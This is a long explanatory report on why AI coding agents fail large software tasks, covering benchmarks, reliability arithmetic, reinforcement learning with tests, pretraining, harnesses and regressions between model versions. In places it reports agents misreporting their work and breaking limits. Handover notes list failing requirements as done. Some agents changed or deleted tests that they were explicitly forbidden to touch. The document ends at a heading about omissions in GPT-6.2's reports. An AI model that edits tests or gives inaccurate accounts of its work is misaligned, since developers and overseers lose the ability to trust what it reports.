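| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues an average of zero messages and obtained just under 2% of the requirements they held.

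The two columns differ so much because an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. If the shared calendar has ten requirements, each with one test, and the agent meets seven, it passes 70% of the tests but does not complete the assignment. An agent that did this on every assignment would score 70% in the first column and zero in the second.

Failures on individual requirements add up quickly, as a rough calculation shows. In its handover notes, Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done, about eight per assignment, and 571 of them (69%) passed their tests. If each of eight requirements had an independent 69% chance of passing, all eight would pass about 5% of the time, which is close to the 6.9% of assignments that Opus 5.5 completed. To complete half of such assignments, it would have to get each requirement right about 92% of the time.

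The researchers also tested whether missing information was the main obstacle by giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. This raised their test scores by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model's completion rate changed.

Because the models and assignments stayed the same, this is good evidence that scattered requirements make agents' work worse, but also that they weren't the main reason for the low completion rate. If failures were independent, GPT-6 Astra's improvement should have multiplied its completions about sixfold on assignments with eight requirements. With only 101 assignments, a rise from 8 completed assignments to 10 could go unnoticed by chance, but hardly a rise to nearly 50. Most assignments probably contain at least one part that GPT-6 Astra couldn't build even with full instructions.

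Faulty tests could produce the same pattern. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. A single unfair test makes an assignment in *SWE-CoWork* impossible to complete, and large assignments have many chances to include one. The 8% may therefore understate how often GPT-6 Astra would satisfy a reasonable employer, but faulty tests wouldn't explain why agents never asked about some requirements.

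### Where the work goes wrong

In the runs examined, Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, even though on average 93% of its first questions went to the colleague responsible for the item on the project board. One reason was poor follow-up. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question, according to Cornelißen.

Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew what it had to build. In 49 runs, the agent stopped with parts of the assignment unfinished.

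Inaccurate handover notes make it harder for a developer to finish an agent's work. Code that passes 63% of the tests might be a useful starting point if the developer knew what was missing. But 255 of the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests, so the developer would have to check those reported as done as well as the open ones. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests.

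These details are somewhat uncertain. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer a missing fact or send a reminder. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, and the researchers describe the links between behaviour and results as exploratory. The test scores don't depend on that classification.

Other tests also show a gap between partial and complete success, but its size varies. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports results from Stripe, a payments company that tested agents on connecting software to its service. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. If a task had five independent checks, each with a 78% chance of passing, about 29% of runs would pass all five. The strict standard is reasonable for payments because an integration that takes a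 payment without recording the sale is of little use.

Some agents can handle work that depends on colleagues, but most models usually fail at it. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour days of office work, each with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a project that includes steps only colleagues can do. New events change the priorities during the day. The agent solves a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

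A strict standard and a need to coordinate therefore do not by themselves keep the best models' completion rates under 10%. Some of the difference may be because Fable 5.2 is newer than the two leaders in the programming study, and some is probably because the assignments in *SWE-CoWork* involved a very large amount of code.

### Changes that spread through a system

The reference solutions in that study add almost 3,000 lines of code on average, spread over 60 files. The human fixes in METR's review of SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines. Changing many files is hard partly because the agent can forget something in each one. The work can also overflow the model's context window, so the agent may be working from a summary by the time it reaches the last files.

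Suppose a calendar's server and phone app are in separate repositories, and an agent is asked to rename the field "start" to "starts_at". If it changes only the server, it may pass all the server's tests, but the app will no longer show when events begin. Someone has to test the two together to find the fault.

*CrossSWE* (2026) tests whether agents can make changes across several repositories that depend on each other, and it verifies that each task requires changing all of them. Earlier benchmarks included tasks involving several repositories, but the agent often had to change only one. In DepBench, for example, the agent repairs a program after a change to an outside library that the program uses. The library's release notes provide clues, but the agent changes only the program's own repository.

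Adding a feature within one project can also require wide changes. *FeatureBench* (2026) builds such tasks automatically from open-source repositories. It has two levels: the agent adds a feature to existing code at the first and builds the same functionality from scratch at the second. The benchmark specifies the interface, meaning how other code will call the new feature, so hidden tests don't require a function name the agent can't know. Running the same model at both levels separates the difficulty of writing a feature from that of fitting it into existing code.

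A large change isn't necessarily a broad one. Replacing an old function name in 60 files may be easy, because the agent can search for the name and run the tests. Adding a permission rule to six files can be harder if each file handles users differently. We can't tell from the lower scores on FrontierCode 2.0 how much breadth alone matters, because the grading also became stricter.

A task from Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) shows how a short request can require wide-ranging changes. A company's billing service sends every invoice without tax, and the agent has to fix it. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Customers with an exemption never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem without stopping the invoice. After a customer pays, the code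 must file the sale with the tax service under the right invoice number.

Although no single rule there is difficult to program, the agent has to find all of them, apply them in the right order and connect several services. A mistake anywhere could result in a customer being charged the wrong amount.

### Private code and rare languages

Language models learn popular programming languages and libraries from a huge amount of public code. Their training data includes far less code in rare languages, and may include none from a company's private libraries or oldest internal systems. Such work should therefore be harder for agents, although they can partly compensate by reading the code available to them.

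To measure how agents perform on private code, Specific Labs licensed production code bases from companies. In September 2026 it tested eight models, each in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, on ten tasks with eight runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, Kimi K3 in 18.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in 16.2%.

Private code may not explain the gap between 38.8% and the 80.3% that leading models reached on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, because the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways. The billing task would be hard in a public repository too, and models may have seen some public solutions during training. A fair comparison would need private and public tasks that match in size, clarity and number of requirements.

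Because there are so few tasks, small gaps in score are weak evidence of a difference between models. If a model went from always failing one task to always passing it, its score would rise by 10 points, twice the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the two OpenAI models is larger. Both ran in Codex, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27 of 80 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13. Models therefore seem able to get better at working with private code, at least when they can read and run it.

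These results give little evidence of how well agents handle rare languages or legacy systems, the old software that many companies still depend on. The environments that Specific Labs lists use Go, Python and Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python, and the headline scores in *SWE-CoWork* combine 11 languages. A company with a payroll system in COBOL, a language from 1959, can't use these results to predict how well an agent would do on it. It would learn more by having an agent attempt a few changes that its staff have already made and comparing the agent's work with theirs.

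Old systems can also lack the tests and documentation that an agent relies on. If nobody can run the payroll program outside the office that uses it, the agent has no quick way to find its own mistakes. A poor result might then have little to do with COBOL, and a good test environment could help more than a model that knows the language better.

### Code that someone will have to change again

An agent can also make its own future work harder by leaving messy code behind. Most benchmarks stop after one change, so the mess doesn't lower the agent's score. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents work on the same program repeatedly. It tests the program's behaviour from the outside, and separately measures how verbose the code becomes and how far its structure deteriorates. Quality problems accumulated as the agents worked.

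This can happen in the calendar program even while every test passes. A developer asks for public holidays, then for repeating events, then for time zones. Each time, the agent copies the existing date code and adjusts the copy. When a user later reports another leap-year bug, someone has to fix it in four places. If an agent fixes only three, the remaining bug may not appear for years.

This kind of decay is easy to miss because no single change looks bad enough to reject. FrontierCode's maintainers tried to prevent it by rejecting a change that printed warnings correctly but bypassed the function meant to handle all warnings. *SlopCodeBench* adds evidence that such shortcuts build up over a series of changes. It dates from March 2026, before Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how fast code deteriorates when those models maintain it.

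An agent could also refactor code as it works. Open-source projects accept refactoring from agents fairly readily, and a developer can ask for it after every few features. But someone first has to notice that the code needs it, which passing tests don't show.

### Judgment without fast feedback

Programming tasks are harder when an agent can't quickly check its decisions. An agent repairing a date function in a calendar app can run a test seconds later. But if it is deciding how the app will store events, it may get no useful feedback, because the wrong choice might only slow the app down once thousands of people share calendars. Research involves many decisions like this, so it provides some of the best evidence on how agents handle them.

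In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

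Two papers are a small sample, and graders who spent months on their own answer may be hard to persuade of a different one. But few people are better able to spot a plausible answer that misses the point. The study also separates two abilities that most coding benchmarks combine. An agent can write and run every experiment correctly and still choose experiments that don't answer the question.

METR (2026) saw a similar weakness when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5 attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and completed some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that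 take several weeks.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that models also did poorly on judgment tasks, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can check that an evaluation runs, but it can't use a program to check whether METR's researchers would learn anything from the result. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models were weak on open-ended work, but said much more research was needed to fully understand this weakness.

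*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) seems to contradict all this, because it found that Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The benchmark has eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and training language models. The tested model describes each experiment, and a second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model's programming ability doesn't affect the result.

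Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard. Each expert had spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the experts and models needed to reach the same score. By this measure, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. An average Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

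The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at producing a better final result.

Feedback may explain why Opus 5.5 did so well here. The benchmark sets the problem and defines success in advance, whereas the agents in the July study had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. After each experiment, the model sees a score on data reserved for checking progress. It can also follow measurements during an experiment and cancel it early. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look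 better than they would be in real research.

Newer models could also explain the difference, since Opus 5.5 came out after the July study. But METR still found weak judgment on its tasks in November, so better models probably don't explain all of it. None of these studies tested agents on the same problem with and without fast feedback, so the effect of feedback remains a plausible inference. It fits what happened inside OpenAI, where agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs, which constantly produce new measurements.

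A software team can sometimes supply the missing feedback. If the team can simulate 10,000 people using shared calendars, an agent can measure which of three ways of storing events is fastest. The design decision then resembles a problem from *TasteVal*. A simulation won't show whether users wanted shared calendars, or whether the developers who later maintain the code will understand it.

### Features of hard tasks, with the evidence for each

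The last column shows how well each result separates the feature from other things that make a task hard.

| Feature | Evidence | Date | Does it isolate the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many requirements, all of them necessary | In *SWE-CoWork*, the leaders passed about 63% of tests but completed under 8% of assignments | November 2026 | Partly; faulty tests could also lower completions |
| Requirements scattered among colleagues | Full instructions in the same study raised test scores by about 16 points, but not completions | November 2026 | Yes, for two models |
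| Changes across many files or services | The same study's solutions averaged almost 3,000 lines in 60 files | November 2026 | No; requirements were also numerous and scattered |
| Private code | Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of runs on ten tasks from Specific Labs | September 2026 | No; there were no matching public tasks |
| Repeated changes to the same program | Quality problems accumulated in *SlopCodeBench* | March 2026 | Partly; newer models may differ |
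| Judgment without fast feedback | Agents did the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues but didn't answer the research questions | July 2026 | Partly; only two papers |
| Judgment with fast feedback | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as experts in the study by Jaffe and Sherburn | October 2026 | Partly; it separates judgment from coding, but every task had fast feedback |

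## Why does each new model widen the range of tasks, and why unevenly?

New models finish more tasks mainly because they make fewer mistakes per step and fix more of the ones they make. The gains are uneven because training favours work that a program can check, and because an agent can fix only the mistakes it notices. Better pretraining, more computation per task and lower prices widen the range further, and each helps some kinds of work more than others.

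### How a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks possible

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then r^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps at which the agent succeeds at a chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(r)

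| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. A gain of half a percentage point in accuracy has this effect only when errors are already rare, as when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% per step. Going from 90% to 90.5% increases the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 6.6 steps to only 6.9.

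The same improvement can also look large to a developer whose tasks take about 100 steps and small to colleagues with tiny fixes or huge projects. When success per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, success on a 10-step task rises from 90% to 95%, on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%, and on a 1,000-step task from almost zero to 0.7%.

Willison (2026) reported such a leap in January, writing that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better models but had suddenly made much harder coding problems solvable. In an interview, Yann Dubois of OpenAI also linked reliability to the feeling that recent progress has been sudden (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

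Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 words in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as good at the first step. The experiment shows that reliability alone can limit how long a task a model can complete, though it tested addition rather than programming.

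### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula r^n doesn't account for agents repairing their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 70% of its errors, only 0.3% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 231. A new model that makes mistakes just as often can therefore finish longer tasks if it is better at debugging.

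Agents repair mistakes more often when feedback clearly identifies them. *LH-Bench* (2026) analysed 96 runs in which agents turned visual designs into code, and found that they corrected about 70% of 590 errors. They recovered from more than 85% of errors when the feedback named the fault and its location, as a compiler does, but from only 17% when the configuration signal was ambiguous. If an agent made errors on 1% of steps, these repair rates would give it a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 462 steps with the clear feedback and 83 steps with the ambiguous signal. Most of the errors in the study were failed tool calls, which are easier to notice than a misread requirement, so the overall repair rate for programming mistakes may well be lower.

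In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models, mostly from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of trouble appeared about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, and did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed runs.

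Some mistakes produce no immediate sign. In one run, GPT-5's command to enter a project's folder failed without a message. GPT-5 then built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

In its original time-horizon paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR noted that newer models adapted to mistakes, while an older GPT-4 had repeated actions that didn't work. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback, so better debugging helps most where tests and error messages are plentiful.

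The formula also assumes that the risk of error stays constant. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers and found that it then made more mistakes of its own. Models that reason before answering didn't show this effect.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) assumes that an agent's risk of failure is constant per unit of time, instead of per step. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' worth. This fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. Ord dropped the assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a more flexible analysis suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on.

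That conclusion doesn't follow either, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of work on one kind of task and with every ten hours on another, and the two kinds are equally common. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant risk of failure per hour, it would succeed on about 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25%, because it still completes half of the easier kind. The hourly risk therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

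Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, they suggest the opposite, that either the risk rises during a task or difficulty grows faster than human time. In the newer release, the result depends on whether METR measured task lengths by timing people or estimated them. So the link between fewer lasting mistakes and longer tasks is well supported, but r^n poorly predicts success on a task much longer than any the agent has tried.

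### Reinforcement learning with tests as the judge

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code and solve science problems, among other things, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). For the leap-year bug in the calendar program, the second stage would go roughly like this:

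1. The company takes the program as it stood before the repair, along with the tests that came with the real fix.
2. The model works on the bug in a harness, several times over, in separate copies of the program.
3. A script runs the hidden tests on each result. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely.
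5. The process repeats with thousands of other tasks.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this all-or-nothing score has become standard. A model learns most from it when its attempts sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A common version compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

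A group of eight attempts contains both a pass and a failure 99% of the time when the agent's success rate is 50%, but only 8% of the time when it is 1%. Tasks just beyond what the agent can do therefore tend to become achievable, while those far beyond its ability stay there until something else improves.

Tests also determine which tasks are suitable for training a model with rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, notes that software gives executable, deterministic feedback, so a reward can be based on tests and on records of how the code ran. This works well for fixing a bug that has good tests, but not for deciding how a calendar should store its events, because no test can measure whether the developers who later work with that design will think it was a good choice.

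Training also gives little reward for maintainability, for the same reason. Suppose one attempt corrects the calendar's shared date function, and another pastes a corrected copy into four files. Both pass the tests and score 1, so training reinforces both approaches equally. This matches what METR's maintainers found when they reviewed code that had passed its tests, and it fits the weak results on open-ended research. But this evidence is only circumstantial, because work that a program can check may also be easier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did improve in code quality, so companies can evidently train for more than passing tests.

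Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues point out that one project may check a feature with a single hard test, and another with a hundred trivial ones. A repair could pass 99% of the tests without fixing the bug. Their method groups tests that give the same results and gives more weight to those that few attempts pass. This gives a more detailed measure of whether the code works, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can maintain it.

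### Training on rubrics

Researchers have begun to add written criteria, or rubrics, to the tests. Huang, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) did this with a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. They had noticed that a test-based score can't discourage mistakes that the agent later corrects, such as calling the same tool repeatedly. It also can't credit good habits in a run that fails because of one late mistake.

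Huang and colleagues had an agent propose several possible next actions, or sequences of actions, as it worked. A second model, which could see the correct fix, compared them on four criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The agent continued with the best option. The researchers kept a run only if it also passed the final tests, then trained a model to imitate 500 such runs. This model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on runs chosen by tests alone, and it had fewer wasteful habits.

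The experiment shows that rubrics can improve how an agent works. It gives little evidence about whether maintainers would like the code, because none of the four criteria measured that and tests determined the final score. The makers of the coding tool Cursor also developed rewards for behaviour when they trained their own model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Maintainers' judgments would be a better source of rewards, but collecting them takes a lot of time. The developers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria spent more than 40 hours on each task, whereas an existing project already has tests. Rubrics can also reward shortcuts. If a rubric gives credit for writing a script that reproduces the bug, a model may earn that credit with a useless script.

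### Pretraining and the choice of data

Companies measure pretraining by the model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. One common form is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

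OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, regards pretraining as the core of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Yet OpenAI's own figures suggest that those other methods can account for years of improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had hardly better pretraining than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. METR's 50% horizon rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

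The figures have weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and its models split text into tokens in different ways. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

A separate estimate gives pretraining a larger share. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download. With pretraining quality held constant, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came from something other than pretraining (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

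Much of the progress in pretraining seems to come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data sets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They used fairly easy tests and far smaller budgets than the leading companies do, so the exact ratio may not hold for a model like Fable 5.2.

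If data matters this much, the choice of training data helps determine which tasks a new model gains. *Composer 2* describes a deliberate effort to match training closely to the work the model would do in Cursor. A model trained mostly on web applications will probably improve at those first, and may not improve at COBOL until later.

Training aimed at particular tasks can also distort measurements. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's first suite, and their descriptions were public. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, which companies had commercial reasons to train on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour ones. There were only about six of the longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had avoided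 training on cybersecurity for safety reasons.

That would be an example of training choices making a model's abilities uneven, but it is a guess based on six tasks. The post doesn't claim that any company deliberately trained for METR's chart. A METR employee replied that other ways of fitting the curve also produce exponential growth. That answers the post's doubts about the mathematics, but a narrow choice of tasks could still make a model trained on the same subjects look more capable than it is.

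### Longer context, more computation and lower prices

A larger context window lets an agent keep more of a project in view, but a model may use a long text less well than a short one. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's past answers with correct ones, so that earlier mistakes could not affect the result. The model was still less accurate after 100 turns than at the start. A window of a given size is therefore more useful in a model that stays accurate as the window fills. That should matter most for changes spread over many files, although the experiment used only short sums and models from 2025.

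Models can also do more work on each task by reasoning longer before they act. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four of Sinha and colleagues' additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100. The difference between the two DeepSeek models reflects both R1's extra training and its longer reasoning. In practice the two go together, because reinforcement learning trains a model to use the extra reasoning tokens.

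More computation can also allow more attempts, although agents often fail the same task every time. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful one. A test can do this for a date function but not for a database design.

This is why a price cut widens the range of tasks unevenly. Let an attempt cost c, checking the result cost v, and having a person do the job cost H. If failed attempts do no other harm and the agent can simply try again, each finished task costs (c + v)/p on average, where p is the agent's success rate. Using the agent saves money when:

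p > (c + v) / H

Suppose a task would cost $100 to do by hand and each agent attempt costs $20. If a script can check the result for free, the agent needs a success rate above 20% to be worth using. If the price of an attempt falls to $5, the required rate falls to 5%. But if a developer has to spend $30 worth of time checking each attempt, the same price cut lowers the required rate only from 50% to 35%. Cheaper models therefore add more tasks that can be checked automatically than tasks that need careful review. If attempts become cheap enough, the cost of review will limit which tasks are worth giving to an agent.

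### Does the harness add to the gain?

A good harness can improve a model's results a lot. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts the guidance Codex receives while it works. On four tasks with runs averaging eight and a half hours, the layer raised the share of checks passed from 29.9% to 37.1%. The main agent also used 32% fewer tokens, though that figure excludes any tokens the layer used.

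How much a harness helps depends on the model. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-5 passed 34% of tasks in a minimal harness and 45% in OpenHands, a fuller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in a third harness, Terminus2, passing 40% compared with 19% in the minimal one. Devstral 2 passed fewer tasks in OpenHands than in the minimal harness. With fewer than 90 tasks and one run of each, small differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's 21-point difference.

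Harness features that make up for a model's bad habits are the most likely to become redundant. A developer might add a reminder to run the tests after every edit, and the next model may do so without being told. The reminder then uses tokens for no benefit. Similarly, developers once had to ask for written reasoning in the prompt, but reasoning models now produce it by themselves. Redundant features could help explain why a harness can use more tokens with each release without raising scores, although poor engineering could too.

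Features that give the model something it can't supply for itself should last longer. However well trained, a model can't see how the calendar looks on a phone unless the harness provides a phone or a simulator. A record of last month's decisions helps a strong model as well as a weak one.

Sometimes the harness limits what the model can do. Lynch watched OpenCode divide a new feature into ten pieces, many of them independent, and then build them one after another. Lynch also complains that harnesses don't pass routine work to a cheaper model. A model that can direct a thousand subagents can't use that ability in a harness that runs one at a time, so some of a new model's potential may appear only months after its release.

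### What sped up progress after 2024?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the best-supported explanation of the speed-up in 2024 and 2025. The arrival of reasoning models coincided with the speed-up, and pretraining at OpenAI barely improved during those years.

Scaling up reinforcement learning may have given a one-time boost. When reinforcement learning takes only 1% of the computation used for training, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by just 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Gains from adding computation to reinforcement learning should slow down as further increases require much more total computation, unless the methods improve.

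In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the leading companies got this boost at different times. OpenAI's scores on ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's pace was that of whichever company was ahead. Anthropic's speed-up might then be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the data are sparse, and the two speed-ups could have different causes.

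The length of task that leading agents can finish still doubles about every three and a half months. Progress should have slowed in 2026 if the boost from reinforcement learning had run out. But progress in pretraining sped up that same year, which could hide a fading boost. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

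That could also be a one-time gain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had not yet exploited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

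Others think AI itself is speeding up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI already accelerates AI development much more than Davidson had expected. This can't explain the speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. It could explain part of the progress in 2026, but so could gw's account. Both could be true, since agents may have helped OpenAI's researchers work through the backlog.

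Faster progress in pretraining hasn't yet sped up gains in overall benchmark scores as sharply. In a December note, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results. If so, a model can predict text much better than its predecessor and still improve less on long programming tasks than its lower loss would suggest.

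## Can a newer model be worse at a task than the one it replaces?

A newer model can solve more tasks overall and still fail some that its predecessor handled, which programmers call a regression. Results can also get worse when the model stays the same, because its maker has changed the harness or has a server fault. Agents also fail by chance, so one failure at a task that used to work doesn't show which of these happened.

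### How an average hides lost tasks

Suppose a team tries two models on the same 100 tasks. The old model solves 60 and the new one solves 75, but the new one fails 8 that the old one solved.

| | New model solves | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Old model fails | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The new model gains 23 tasks and loses 8, so its score rises by 15 points. Another model could also reach 75 by gaining 15 tasks and losing none, and a benchmark chart would not show the difference. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that change the overall score equally, although one loses 1 of 10 items and the other loses 3.

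When the new model fails an item that the old model got right, researchers call it a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's successes that flip this way, here 8 out of 60, or 13%.

This research is older than coding agents. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of search systems, traces it to work from 2020 on keeping new machine-learning systems compatible with the ones they replace. In 2021, Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in computer vision, and Xie and colleagues studied them in language models. By 2024 researchers were trying to prevent the flips, for example by blending the old model's parameters with the new one's. A team that rents a commercial model can't do that because it has no access to the parameters.

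Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, on short programming problems. They counted negative flips, which are problems that the older version solved and the newer one failed. On the HumanEval benchmark, the older models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each newer model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the earlier successes. In one problem, n cars drive in each direction along a road, and the program must count the collisions. Qwen2.5 gave the right answer, n × n, but Qwen3 gave n(n−1)/2, the number of pairs within one group of n cars.

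Some of the lost problems were ones the old model had barely managed, but Sheng and Lu found that its low confidence explained only part of the pattern, and less of it on harder tasks. They also looked for warning signs in the models' outputs, but no single sign worked best for every task and update.

These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote single functions and didn't use a separate reasoning phase. The results show that regressions occur with ordinary updates, but not how often a coding agent starts failing a task it could previously do when one leading model replaces another.

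### What GPT-6.2 left out of its reports

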